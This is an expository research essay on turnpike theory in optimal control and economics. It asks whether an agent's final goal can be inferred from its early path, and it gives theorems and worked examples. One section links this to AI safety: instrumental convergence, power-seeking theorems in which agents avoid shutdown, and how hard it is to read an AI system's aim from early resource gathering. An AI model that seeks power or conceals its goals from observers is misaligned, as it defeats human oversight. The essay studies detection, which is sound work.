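# Goal signatures in near-turnpike trajectories: whether an agent's final aims show before its path diverges

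## The turnpike, the observer and the question

Turnpike theory is a body of results in mathematical economics and control theory about long-range plans. A planner starts with some stocks of resources, wants to reach a goal by a fixed date, and chooses how to build up, convert and use the stocks. When the date is far off, the best plan usually stays close to one particular path of accumulation for most of the period, and that path is the same for a wide range of starting points and goals. Planners with different goals may therefore follow nearly the same path for most of the period, and the question is whether an observer who sees only the early part can tell which goal a planner is pursuing.

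### The motorway comparison

The idea grew out of a growth model that John von Neumann published in the 1930s, in which production turns this period's goods into next period's goods. The best mix of goods in the model is the one that lets all stocks grow in fixed proportions at the highest rate. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, date the subject to a memorandum that Paul Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949. The name comes from a 1958 book on linear programming by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow. Their planner starts with certain stocks and wants as much as possible of some other mix at the end. They compared the fastest steady growth to a toll motorway, "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads" (reprinted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*). The best route between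 two neighbouring villages may never touch the motorway, but on a long trip it is better to drive out of the way to reach it. So in the middle years of a long plan, the planner should hold the mix that grows fastest, even if nobody wants that mix at the end.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) made the same point with a drive from Boston to Los Angeles and a twenty-year development plan. He also summarized the theorem, saying that as the horizon grows, the plan stays within a small distance of the turnpike for a larger fraction of its time.

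In symbols, write $x_t$ for the stocks at date $t$ and $T$ for the horizon, the date at which the plan ends. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, describe a planner who starts from fixed stocks $x_0$ and chooses all the later ones so as to make this total as large as possible:

$$L(x_0, x_1) + L(x_1, x_2) + \dots + L(x_{T-1}, x_T) + S(x_T).$$

Here $L$ is what the planner earns in each period and $S$ is what the final stocks are worth. (In an older version there is no $S$, and the planner must reach a prescribed $x_T$.) The turnpike $x^*$ is the stock level that gives the highest $L$ if the planner holds it forever. The classical theorem is that for any tolerance $\epsilon$ there is a number of periods $T_0$ such that, for every horizon $T$ of at least $2T_0$, the optimal path stays within $\epsilon$ of $x^*$ from date $T_0$ to date $T - T_0$. $T_0$ does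 not grow with $T$, so if $T_0$ is 5, a plan of 20 periods has 10 near the turnpike and a plan of 200 periods has 190.

One standard proof of this, the value-loss method, compares a plan with a benchmark that goes to the turnpike, stays there and leaves in time to meet its final aim. Getting on and off the turnpike loses some value $K$, which is the same whether the benchmark stays there for 50 periods or 500. Now suppose that each period spent more than $\epsilon$ away from the turnpike loses at least $\delta$. A plan with more than $K/\delta$ such periods does worse than the benchmark, so it can't be optimal. (The full proof also allows for the value of the stocks in hand, which stays bounded.) The argument limits how long an optimal path can stay far from the turnpike. It puts much less restriction on small movements within $\epsilon$ of it, where any trace of the planner's final aim would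 have to be during the middle of the plan.

### Opening, middle and closing

A long optimal path usually has an opening phase, in which it moves from its start to the turnpike, a long middle phase near the turnpike, and a closing phase, in which it leaves. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates this with a fishery. The planner sets a fishing rate between 0 and 5, and the best steady density of fish is 2.75. If the density starts at 0.5, the optimal plan is not to fish until the stock has recovered to 2.75. If it starts at 4.5, the optimal plan is to fish at the maximum rate until the stock has fallen to 2.75. In both cases the planner then holds the stock there with a fishing rate of 2.25, and switches to the maximum rate shortly before the end, since fish left in the water at date $T$ have no value in this problem.

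In the fishery the path sits exactly on the steady state during the middle phase, but in many smoother problems it only comes close. Trélat and Zuazua describe a simple plan for such problems that is nearly as good as the optimum: drive the system to the turnpike in one unit of time, hold it there until one unit before the end, then drive it to the destination. An agent that followed this plan exactly would act identically for every destination until date $T-1$. The optimal path differs slightly from the plan, and part of that difference depends on the destination. An observer watching an optimal agent before $T-1$ can therefore learn about the destination only from a refinement that makes the plan slightly better.

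The economist Lionel McKenzie widened the theory in the 1970s. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved turnpike theorems for economies whose technology and tastes change over time, without assuming that a best balanced path exists. In such an economy there may be no fixed point to stay near, and the theorems are really about optimal paths staying near one another. Khan and Piazza trace to the same paper a distinction between three turnpikes:

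- The middle turnpike is the classical result, for paths that may differ at both ends.
- The late turnpike concerns plans without an end date, which come together in the distant future whatever stocks they start from.
- The early turnpike concerns finite paths that, in McKenzie's later wording, "start from the same initial stocks, but have different terminal stocks", and that bunch together in their early periods.

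The early turnpike is the part of the classical theory closest to the observer's problem. It makes goals hard to infer, because paths with different final aims bunch together early on. But two paths can lie within $\epsilon$ of each other and still differ by an amount that a good instrument would detect.

### Two kinds of payoff

The terms $L$ and $S$ correspond to two ways of having a goal. A terminal payoff depends only on the state reached at the horizon, as when a government cares only about the size of its merchant fleet on the last day of a twenty-year plan. A running payoff comes in at every moment. In *Dissipativity and optimal control*, Grüne (2021) gives the example of an investor who puts $x$ into a company, gets back $5x^{0.34}$ one period later, and divides the return between consumption and new investment to maximise the sum of the logarithms of consumption. The investor keeps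 about 2.23 in the company most of the time and runs the investment down to zero at the end. Grüne computed the path for horizons from 5 to 19 periods, and the number of periods spent away from 2.23 did not rise with the horizon.

Economists started with the first kind, the 1958 planner who cared about final stocks. In the following decade they turned to planners who care about consumption along the way, as in Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving.

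The difference matters to an observer because the two kinds of goal affect different parts of the path. Of the two, only the running payoff affects the steady state in problems like the fishery. Adding a reward for fish left at date $T$ leaves the best steady density at 2.75, but doubling the weight that the running cost puts on fish density, from 1 to 2, lowers it to 2.5. So two agents with different terminal payoffs can share a turnpike, while agents with different running payoffs may be on different ones. The original growth model has no running payoff, and technology alone determines its turnpike.

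### What counts as a signature

Real paths are only near the turnpike, and early on the gap between path and turnpike mostly doesn't reveal the goal. The early gap comes mainly from the starting point, and agents with quite different goals can share a starting point. In the fishery, two planners with exactly the same goal begin differently, one by banning fishing and the other by fishing at the maximum rate, because they started with different stocks.

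What carries information about the goal is the difference between the paths that two goals would produce. Take goals A and B, the same initial stocks, the same technology and the same horizon, and let $x^A(t)$ and $x^B(t)$ be the two optimal paths. The goal signature is

$$d_{AB}(t) = x^A(t) - x^B(t).$$

Suppose the turnpike is at 100 machines and both agents start with 20. Some periods later, agent A has 61 machines and agent B has 60. Both are about 40 machines short of the turnpike, so the observer can tell them apart only by the one-machine difference between them, which is the signature.

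The first problem that Trélat and Zuazua treat shows the cancellation exactly. It has linear dynamics, a quadratic running cost and a prescribed end state $x_1$. Because the equations are linear, the optimal path's deviation from the turnpike $\bar x$ is a sum of one part that comes from the start and one that comes from the end:

$$x(t) - \bar x = \Phi(t)\,(x_0 - \bar x) + \Psi(t)\,(x_1 - \bar x).$$

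The matrices $\Phi(t)$ and $\Psi(t)$ depend on the technology, the running cost and the horizon, but not on the destination. If two agents differ only in their destination, subtracting one path from the other cancels the term for their shared start and leaves $d_{AB}(t) = \Psi(t)(x_1^A - x_1^B)$. For given destinations, the gap between the paths long before the end therefore depends on how large $\Psi(t)$ is at those dates.

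A signature is always defined for a pair of goals, so how visible a goal is depends on which rival it is compared with. At date 0 the signature in stocks is zero by construction, although the first decision, and with it the rate of investment, may already differ. The definition does not require a steady state, so it also applies to the changing economies that McKenzie studied. The divergence is the point at which the signature becomes large enough to see without special measurement, and the observer would like to know the goal before then.

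### Where to look, and what the observer knows

An observer might look for a signature in three places. One is the choice of resources. A planner who wants ships at the end and a planner who wants houses will both build steelworks and power stations, but the first may build slightly more dockside capacity along the way. Another is speed, or how much of its current output the agent reinvests in growth. The last is the opening phase, including how long the agent takes to reach the turnpike and what it builds first. Models with a single stock, such as the fishery and Grüne's investor, can't show anything about the choice of resources. This limitation matters because the 1958 argument was mainly about the mix of resources.

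The basic version of the problem makes assumptions that favor the observer. The observer knows the starting stocks, the technology and the horizon $T$, has a list of candidate goals, and sees the agent's stocks and decisions up to the present date without error, but can't see the agent's plans or ask about them. The agent pursues its goal optimally and doesn't try to hide it. If the signature is too small to use under these conditions, it will be no easier to use in practice. Whether a large signature is usable in practice still depends heavily on the assumptions. An observer who is wrong about the starting stocks will mistake the effect of the start for an effect of the goal, and an observer who doesn't know $T$ may be unable to tell a different goal from a different deadline.

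### Why the question comes up for AI

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have a similar idea. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, an agent turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An agent with some other large computation to run might want the same computers.

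*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this in theorems. Its agents move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A goal is a reward function, which lists how much each state is worth. The power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A dead end then has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The main argument relies on counting reward functions. If the agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, then swapping the rewards of the left options with those of their copies turns any reward function that makes left best into one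 that makes right best. Some further reward functions also favour right. In environments with this kind of symmetry, which include many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

In their survey of related work, Turner and colleagues cite McKenzie's 1976 paper as an earlier study of convergence, alongside convergent evolution in biology. They offer it as a parallel and do not derive their theorems from it. They count how many goals favour an action, whereas a turnpike theorem concerns how close whole paths come to each other. Their result is also about optimal policies, not the policies that trained systems learn, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

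Still, both point to the same difficulty in judging an AI system by its early conduct. If nine candidate goals in ten make it optimal to gather computing power, an observer who sees an agent gathering it can rule out one in ten at most. The remaining goals might still lead the agent to buy different chips, or to buy them at a different speed or in a different order, but counting the goals that favour the same broad action can't show whether they do.

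The question is how large the goal signature is at each date, in which of the three places it appears, and whether an observer could use it to infer the final aim before the paths diverge. No study has tested this from end to end, so the evidence has to be pieced together from different kinds of work. Theorems bound the signature for whole classes of problems, but often with constants that nobody has calculated. Computed examples give actual sizes for one model at a time. Identification results establish what perfect data could reveal, and detection calculations add noise and an agent that may want to hide its aim. Experiments use real planners, trained policies and language models, mostly over short horizons. Field data on investors and households cover decades of accumulation, but researchers rarely have an independent record of what people were saving for.

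## How much an end goal changes the path before the end

Suppose agents A and B differ only in what they want at the horizon. For example, A wants 50 ships on the last day and B wants 51, or A can sell each ship for slightly more on that day than B can. They share a turnpike, so the goal signature comes entirely from the end of the plan. The oldest theorems only limit the number of periods in which the signature can be large. Later theorems show that it is exponentially smaller the more time remains, and in simple problems this result is enough to calculate the signature.

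Mathematically, any goal can be rewritten as a terminal goal. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (Caillau, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to add a variable that accumulates the running cost and make the agent's goal depend on its final value. But the turnpike theorems do not cover this variable, because it only adds up past costs and has no level to which the agent returns it. The important distinction is therefore whether the goal depends only on the final amounts of real resources.

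### What the older theorems leave open

Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, studied a planner who judges a path entirely by the stocks at the end, in a von Neumann economy with constant returns to scale. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the path of balanced growth except for a finite number of periods, and that number does not depend on how long the plan is. Closeness is measured by the proportions between stocks, because the stocks themselves keep growing. Radner's proof introduced the value-loss method.

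This limits the total time in which two goals can look different to an observer. Suppose that no best path spends more than 12 periods outside the tolerance. Planners A and B can then differ by more than twice the tolerance in at most 24 periods, which is under 5% of a plan of 500. But the theorem doesn't specify when those periods occur. They could all come at the end or include the first dozen, in which case an observer would learn the goal almost at once. Later versions, such as Kolokoltsov and Yang's, place the exceptional periods near the two ends of the plan but still don't limit how much the opening phase depends on the goal.

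Of McKenzie's three turnpikes, only the early one concerns how goals affect the opening phase. Its paths bunch around the plan of an agent with no end date. HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, part of an online reference on the history of economic thought, describes a one-stock growth model in which the best plan without an end date goes straight to the steady state and stays there. The further away the end date, the more a finite plan resembles that one. A planner with a distant end date therefore acts almost as if it had no final aim during the opening phase.

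"Almost" could still allow a sizable difference, depending on how fast the difference shrinks. If the difference between two goals shrank in proportion to $1/T$, a twenty-year plan would show a twentieth of it in the first year, and a careful observer could easily detect it. An exponential decline would leave far less.

### The exponential theorem and its proof

The standard theorem with a rate concerns linear systems with quadratic costs. Trélat and Zuazua consider an agent with $n$ stocks $x(t)$ and actions $u(t)$ that solves

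$$\min \int_0^T \left(y^\top Q\,y + w^\top U\,w\right)dt, \qquad \dot x = Ax + Bu,$$

with $x(0)=x_0$ and $x(T)=x_1$. The agent would like to have $x_d$ and do $u_d$ at every moment, and it pays for the departures $y=x-x_d$ and $w=u-u_d$. The matrices $Q$ and $U$ are positive definite, so every departure costs something. The pair $(A,B)$ is controllable, which means that the actions can steer the stocks to any combination. The turnpike $(\bar x,\bar u)$ is the cheapest steady state.

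The theorem is that there are constants $C$, $\nu$ and $T_0$ such that, for every horizon $T\ge T_0$ and every date $t$,

$$\|x(t)-\bar x\| + \|u(t)-\bar u\| + \|\lambda(t)-\bar\lambda\| \;\le\; C\left(\|x_0-\bar x\|+\|x_1-\bar x\|\right)\left(e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}\right).$$

The constants depend on the four matrices but not on the horizon, the start or the destination. Here $\lambda$ is the costate, a vector of shadow prices that measure how much the agent would value one more unit of each stock at date $t$, and $\nu$ is the decay rate.

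The proof starts from Pontryagin's maximum principle, the basic theorem of optimal control, which gives the best action as $u = u_d + U^{-1}B^\top\lambda$. The agent therefore responds to the current prices $\lambda$. These prices follow their own differential equation, and together with the stocks they form a linear system of $2n$ equations. The destination $x_1$ enters only as a condition at date $T$, not in the equations themselves, so it can affect today's action only through today's prices.

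Next, subtract the steady state. The deviations of stocks and prices from the turnpike then satisfy an equation with no constant term:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x-\bar x\\ \lambda-\bar\lambda\end{pmatrix} = M\begin{pmatrix}x-\bar x\\ \lambda-\bar\lambda\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}A & BU^{-1}B^\top\\ Q & -A^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

The argument now depends on the eigenvalues of $M$. Deviations shrink over time if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grow if it is positive. If the real part were zero, they would do neither, and the argument would fail. Trélat and Zuazua rule this out by contradiction. If $M$ had such an eigenvalue, its two rows would combine into an equation in which two squared lengths add up to zero. Both lengths would then be zero, and no action would respond to some pattern of prices, which contradicts controllability. Because $M$ is a Hamiltonian matrix,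 it has an eigenvalue with a positive real part for every one with a negative real part. The turnpike is therefore a saddle point with $n$ stable directions and $n$ unstable ones.

The last step uses the start and the destination. Write the deviation of the stocks as $a(t)+b(t)$, where $a$ lies in the stable directions and $b$ in the unstable ones. Then $a$ shrinks going forward from date 0, and $b$ shrinks going backward from date $T$:

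$$\|a(t)\|\le C_1e^{-\nu t}\|a(0)\|, \qquad \|b(t)\|\le C_2e^{-\nu(T-t)}\|b(T)\|.$$

The boundary conditions are $a(0)+b(0)=x_0-\bar x$ and $a(T)+b(T)=x_1-\bar x$. On a long horizon $b(0)$ and $a(T)$ are tiny, so the start fixes $a$ and the destination fixes $b$, each almost independently of the other. The equal numbers matter here because each end of the plan supplies $n$ conditions, exactly enough to determine $n$ directions. The proof also shows that each deviation in stocks belongs to exactly one path that dies out, so a condition on stocks alone is sufficient. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

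As it stands, the theorem is not much use to the observer. Applied to A and B separately, it limits the gap between them by a sum that still contains $e^{-\nu t}$, and near date 0 that term is close to 1. It would allow the two agents to act quite differently in the opening phase. But the same proof yields a better bound if one subtracts B's path from A's before estimating anything. The start cancels, which leaves $\Delta a(0)+\Delta b(0)=0$ and $\Delta a(T)+\Delta b(T)=x_1^A-x_1^B$. Once $T$ is long enough, it follows that

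$$\|d_{AB}(t)\| \;\le\; 2C_2\,\|x_1^A-x_1^B\|\left(e^{-\nu(T-t)} + C_1e^{-\nu(T+t)}\right).$$

The first term is the influence of the destination, which fades going backward from the end. The second term is needed because the starting stocks are fixed. At date 0 it is equal and opposite to whatever influence reaches that date, and it then dies out going forward. Both terms are of order $e^{-\nu T}$ at the beginning. The term $e^{-\nu t}$ is absent because it came entirely from the shared start.

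The signature never disappears in these problems, because paths with different goals differ in stocks or prices at every date. Trélat and Zuazua point out that stocks and prices never reach $(\bar x,\bar\lambda)$ together, because a path that did would stay there forever. By the same reasoning, if A and B had the same stocks and prices at any date, they would follow the same path throughout and could not arrive at different destinations.

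### Changing the reward instead of the destination

A prescribed destination is a rigid kind of goal. Huang and Song (2026), in *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*, treat the more natural case, in which the agent is free to end anywhere and values the final stocks by a reward function $r(x_T)$. The dynamics may be nonlinear, and time runs in periods. The agent maximises $r(x_T)$ minus the sum of its running costs. For two rewards $r^A$ and $r^B$ and the same starting stocks, they prove that

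$$\|x_t^A-x_t^B\| + \|u_t^A-u_t^B\| \;\le\; C\,e^{-a(T-t)}\,\max\|\nabla r^A-\nabla r^B\|$$

for any rate $a$ below a number $\gamma$ that comes from the eigenvalues at the steady state. In particular, the first actions differ by at most a constant times $e^{-aT}$. The constant may depend on the choice of $a$ but not on the horizon. The right-hand side contains slopes and not levels, because a bonus that the agent receives wherever it ends up gives it no reason to act differently.

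As in the proof above, the marginal value of each stock at the horizon must equal the slope of the reward. A different reward means a different final marginal value, and the difference shrinks by a constant factor with each period back from the horizon. The same bound also holds for the marginal values at date 0, so two agents with different rewards would place almost the same value on an extra unit of any starting stock. An observer who could make them bid for more machines on the first day would be no better at telling their goals apart than one who only watched what they built.

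Huang and Song tested the decay rate on a problem with two stocks and one action. Without any action, the first stock grows by half each period and the second loses 40%. They added a small nonlinear term to the dynamics, changed the terminal reward slightly, and computed how much the first action changed for horizons of 20, 25, 30 and 35 periods. The theoretical rate is $\gamma = 0.587$, and the fitted rates were between 0.5871 and 0.5873. At that rate, the reward's influence on the first action falls by 44% with each period added to the plan. Over 20 periods it falls to 8 millionths of its original size, before multiplying by the constant. Huang and Song built the problem to check the mathematics, so the test can't show that real agents have decay rates near 0.587 per period.

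When they changed only the curvature of the reward and left its slope at the turnpike the same, the rate doubled, to a fitted 1.172 against a predicted 1.173. Two such rewards imply different prices only to the extent that the agent ends away from the turnpike. If neither reward pulls it away, its final distance from the turnpike is just what remains of its starting distance, which has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-\gamma T}$. The effect of the resulting price difference shrinks by $e^{-\gamma T}$ again between the end of the path and the start. Over 20 periods the combined factor is about 6 in 100 billion. A goal of having more ships therefore leaves a much larger early trace than a goal of being less tolerant of missing the usual number, although both traces are very small.

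The two-stock problem also bears on the choice of resources, one of the three places where an observer might look. The problem has two unstable directions, and the influence of the end fades at a rate of 0.587 per period along one and about 1.00 along the other. If the two influences are equal at the horizon, the one that fades faster is less than 2% of the other ten periods earlier. Long before the end, the signature therefore consists almost entirely of one mixture of stocks. The technology and the running cost determine that mixture, and the goal determines only the size and sign of the signature. A planner who wants ships and a planner who wants houses would both show a slight excess or shortage of the same mixture.

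The theorem requires a steady state at which the agent's actions are not at their limits, the saddle structure (no eigenvalue on the borderline between shrinking and growing), and an end condition that pins down the unstable directions. A reward that rises steeply enough at an increasing rate can violate the last requirement. The theorem is also local, so the starting stocks must be near the turnpike, and the slope of the reward there must be near the steady-state price. In the test problem, the general theorem guarantees only a small neighbourhood, with a radius of about 0.02 for the simplest end condition and 0.0015 for the curved reward. The guarantee is conservative, since separate numerical checks confirmed solutions about twenty times as far out as the second figure. But the theorem doesn't by itself cover an agent that starts with a fifth of the machines it will eventually hold.

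Another limitation is that Huang and Song's solutions are stationary, meaning they satisfy the first-order conditions, and a stationary plan may not be the best one. Huang and Song show that the stationary plan is the unique best one when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the terminal reward doesn't curve upward. For nonlinear problems, the question of what condition guarantees this for all horizons at once remains open.

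Two earlier papers work with plans that are at least locally optimal. In *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, Na and Anitescu (2019) show that changing the problem's data at stage $i$ changes the best plan at stage $k$ by at most a constant times $\rho^{|k-i|}$, where $\rho$ is below 1 and independent of the horizon. They assume that the agent can steer the system fully within a bounded number of steps, that the data stay bounded, and that the cost curves upward by at least a fixed amount along every feasible change of plan. The more it curves, the faster the decay they can prove. The cost need not be convex. In their numerical test, the agent is rewarded for moving its single stock away from a reference level, and only the cost of acting discourages this. They disturbed the middle stage of plans with 40 and 60 stages, and the logarithm of the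 effect fell linearly with distance in both directions, apart from some fluctuations.

Their theorem covers changes to the starting stocks and to any stage before the last, but not to the terminal payoff itself. The nearest it comes to a final aim is a payoff in the last period before the horizon. Shin and Zavala (2021), in *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization*, include the final cost. If $d_j$ stands for the data at stage $j$, and $N$ is the last stage, the change in the plan at stage $i$ is at most

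$$\sum_{j} \Upsilon\rho^{|i-j|}\,\|d_j-d_j'\|,$$

where $\Upsilon$ and $\rho$ again do not depend on the horizon. For two agents that differ only in their terminal payoff, every term is zero except the last, which leaves $\Upsilon\rho^{N-i}\|d_N-d_N'\|$. Goals that differ in their running payoffs also have terms with $j$ close to $i$, and these have hardly shrunk at all.

Shin and Zavala derive the decay from controllability and observability, two properties that engineers already know how to check. Observability here means that every kind of departure from the plan affects the running cost within a bounded number of steps. This explains why an agent's final aim shows so little early on. An agent that wants something unusual at the end could start collecting it on the first day, but holding it would then add to the running cost for the whole plan. If holding it didn't affect the running cost,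 the agent would save nothing by waiting. In their test with a model of a four-rotor drone, the effect of a disturbance faded with distance in time when both properties were strong, but they saw no such fading after they removed one control's effect and the cost of several errors.

These theorems give answers of the same form but cover different problems. Huang and Song's is the most exact for a change of terminal reward because its rate comes directly from the eigenvalues. Shin and Zavala's applies to a wider range of problems, including ones whose technology changes over time, but its $\rho$ comes from general bounds and may be far from the true rate. With any of these theorems, calculating the size of the signature in a given case requires a value for the constant, so an example in which nothing has to be estimated is helpful.

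### One resource, worked in full

Let $x$ be the amount by which an agent's only stock exceeds its best steady level, so that the turnpike is $x=0$. The agent chooses the speed of change $u$ and solves

$$\min\int_0^T\left(\nu^2x^2+u^2\right)dt, \qquad \dot x=u, \qquad x(0)=x_0, \qquad x(T)=x_1.$$

It pays for being away from the turnpike and for moving fast. The number $\nu$ sets the balance between the two costs.

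In this problem the shadow price equals the action, so $\lambda=u$, and its equation is $\dot\lambda=\nu^2x$. The matrix $M$ has the rows $(0,1)$ and $(\nu^2,0)$, and its eigenvalues are $-\nu$ and $\nu$, one stable and one unstable. Combining the two equations gives $\ddot x=\nu^2x$, so every optimal path is a mixture of $e^{-\nu t}$ and $e^{\nu t}$. Choosing the mixture that fits both ends gives

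$$x(t) = x_0\,\frac{\sinh \nu(T-t)}{\sinh \nu T} + x_1\,\frac{\sinh \nu t}{\sinh \nu T},$$

where $\sinh z=(e^z-e^{-z})/2$. The first term depends only on the start and the second only on the destination. For two agents with the same start and with destinations one unit apart, the goal signature is therefore

$$d_{AB}(t)=\frac{\sinh \nu t}{\sinh \nu T},$$

and their actions differ by its derivative, $\nu\cosh\nu t/\sinh\nu T$, where $\cosh z=(e^z+e^{-z})/2$. With $\nu=1$ and $T=20$ the values are as follows.

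| Date | Time to go | Difference in stock | Difference in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.0000000041 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.0000000048 | 0.0000000064 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.00000031 | 0.00000031 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agents' first actions differ by 4 parts in a billion, although their stocks will end one unit apart. Halfway through, their stocks differ by 0.00005 units. This difference reaches 1% of its final size at about date 15.4 and 10% at about date 17.7.

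The agent waits because it is penalized for time spent away from the turnpike. Suppose it starts on the turnpike and has to end one unit above it. Moving at a constant speed for the whole period would give a total penalty of about 6.7, nearly all of it for being away from the turnpike. The best plan has a penalty of 1.0. It makes most of the move in the last few units of time, and starts slightly early only because moving very fast is also penalized.

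A longer horizon gives the observer no extra warning. With $T=200$ the signature reaches 10% at date 197.7, again 2.3 units before the end, and the first actions differ by about $3\times10^{-87}$. A weaker pull towards the turnpike makes the signature show earlier. With $\nu=0.1$ and $T=20$, the first actions differ by 0.028 and the stocks at date 10 by 0.32. The product $\nu T$ determines how much of the signature is present at the start, so a twenty-year plan may be long or short for this purpose, depending on how heavily the objective penalizes being off the turnpike.

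The formula also reproduces Huang and Song's two rates. Suppose the agent may end anywhere and receives a price $q$ for each unit it holds at the end. The signature of two different prices is again proportional to $\sinh\nu t$. With $\nu=1$ and $T=20$, a difference of 2 in the price changes the first action by 4 parts in a billion, the same as a difference of one unit in the destination. The doubled rate appears when one agent doesn't care where it ends and another pays a penalty of $x(T)^2$. Both rewards are flat at the turnpike, so they differ only in curvature. For each unit of distance between the start and the turnpike, the first actions differ by $1-\tanh 20\approx 2e^{-40}$, or about $8.5\times10^{-18}$, where the exponent 40 is $2\nu T$.

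### Why the opening phase is the worst place to look

The agent moves a long way in the opening phase, but this movement reveals very little about its goal. Suppose both agents start at 10, with A heading for 5 and B for 6. In the first unit of time each moves from 10 to about 3.7, the largest movement either makes until the closing phase, yet their positions then differ by only 5 billionths. The movement reveals the starting position, which the observer already knew, the location of the turnpike, and the value of $\nu$, but the two agents share all three.

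By date 10 the agents have almost stopped. A is 0.00068 above the turnpike and B is 0.00073 above it. The difference is tiny, but it is about 7% of the whole deviation, compared with about a billionth at date 1. The share of the deviation that depends on the goal rises steadily even as the deviation shrinks. Each later moment in the middle of the plan therefore gives more information about the goal than the whole opening phase did, even though little happens there.

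Errors in the assumed starting stock make the goal even harder to detect early in the path. An error of one unit shifts the predicted path by $\sinh\nu(T-t)/\sinh\nu T$, which is the goal signature reversed in time. The two are equal at the midpoint. At date 1, misjudging the starting stock by 13 billionths of a unit produces as large a discrepancy as the difference between the two goals, whereas at date 15 it would take an error of 22,000 units.

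This sensitivity also affects people who compute optimal paths by the shooting method, in which they guess the initial price, run the equations forward, see where the path ends, and correct the guess. Caillau and colleagues list the need for a good approximation of the price as one of the method's major drawbacks. With $\nu=1$ and $T=20$, an error of one billionth in the guess makes the path miss the destination by 0.24. An observer who tries to work out the destination from the first action has to do the same calculation, so any error in measuring that action is multiplied by the same factor of about 240 million.

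## When the goal shows early, and when it never shows

The tiny signatures in the one-resource example depend on several assumptions. Both agents have the same running cost, every departure from the turnpike adds to their cost, only cost limits how fast they can move, they don't discount the future, and their costs are smooth. If one of these assumptions fails, the signature can be large on the first day or exactly zero until shortly before the end. The worked numbers below are original calculations unless a source is named, and most come from changing only one assumption in the one-resource example.

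### Goals that change the turnpike

Suppose the agents differ in how much of the stock they would like to have at every moment. Agent A pays $\nu^2(x-a)^2+u^2$ and agent B pays the same with $b$ in place of $a$. On a long horizon, and until the closing phase, A's path is

$$x^A(t)=a+(x_0-a)e^{-\nu t}.$$

A's first action is $\nu(a-x_0)$ and B's is $\nu(b-x_0)$, so they differ by $\nu(a-b)$ whatever the starting stock $x_0$. At date $t$, their stocks differ by $(a-b)(1-e^{-\nu t})$. With $\nu=1$ and targets one unit apart, the first actions differ by 1, about 240 million times as much as when the agents had destinations one unit apart and a 20-period horizon. The stocks differ by 0.63 at date 1 and 0.95 at date 3. These differences don't shrink with a longer horizon.

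The timing of the payoff matters more than its being a running one. If the target $a(s)$ varies over time, the first action is

$$u(0)=-\nu x_0+\nu^2\int_0^\infty e^{-\nu s}a(s)\,ds,$$

so targets further in the future count for exponentially less. If B shares A's target until date 10 and has its own only from then on, the first actions differ by $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, per unit. A running goal that starts late therefore leaves almost as little early trace as a terminal goal does.

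Some running payoffs don't move the turnpike. An agent may also have a preferred action, as in Trélat and Zuazua's theorem. In the one-resource example, though, the stock is steady only when the action is zero, so a preferred speed of growth can't affect where it settles. Suppose A prefers to grow at speed 1 and B at speed 0, and both may end with any stock. A's penalty for acting is $(u-1)^2=u^2-2u+1$. The middle term adds up to $-2(x(T)-x(0))$ over the whole plan, so A's preference for growth is equivalent to a reward of 2 for each unit of final stock, and it affects the early path just as little as that reward would.

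Grüne uses the general form of this equivalence to analyse controllers that replan repeatedly. For any function $\lambda$ of the state, we can add the amount it falls in each period to the running cost and add $\lambda$ to the terminal cost. The changes cancel over the plan, so the best plan stays the same. Without discounting, then, a shipping company that pays its manager for every ship added to the fleet gives the same incentive as one that pays only for the size of the fleet on the last day. Although the first scheme pays out every year, it would show no more in the manager's early decisions than the second.

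Limits on action can hide even a difference between turnpikes. In Faulwasser and Grüne's fishery, one planner might have a best steady density of 2.75 and another 2.5. If both start at 0.5, neither fishes at first, and the two stocks grow identically until they reach 2.5 at date 0.44. The planner whose best density is 2.5 then starts fishing, and the other waits until date 0.48. Faulwasser and Grüne use a horizon of 1.0 for this start, so an observer sees no difference for the first 44% of the plan.

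### Stocks that cost nothing to keep

If being away from the turnpike costs nothing, the agent in the one-resource example has no reason to wait. It minimises $\int_0^T u^2\,dt$, and the cheapest way to cover a given distance in a given time is to move at constant speed. The path is a straight line, and for each unit of difference in destination the signature is

$$d_{AB}(t)=\frac{t}{T}.$$

Suppose one buyer must deliver 1,000 bars of gold in twenty years and another must deliver 1,100. Storage is free, but buying quickly is expensive. The first buys 50 bars a year and the second 55, so an observer who can count the purchases sees a 10% difference in the first year. A longer horizon $T$ still shrinks the gap between their yearly purchases, but only in proportion to $1/T$.

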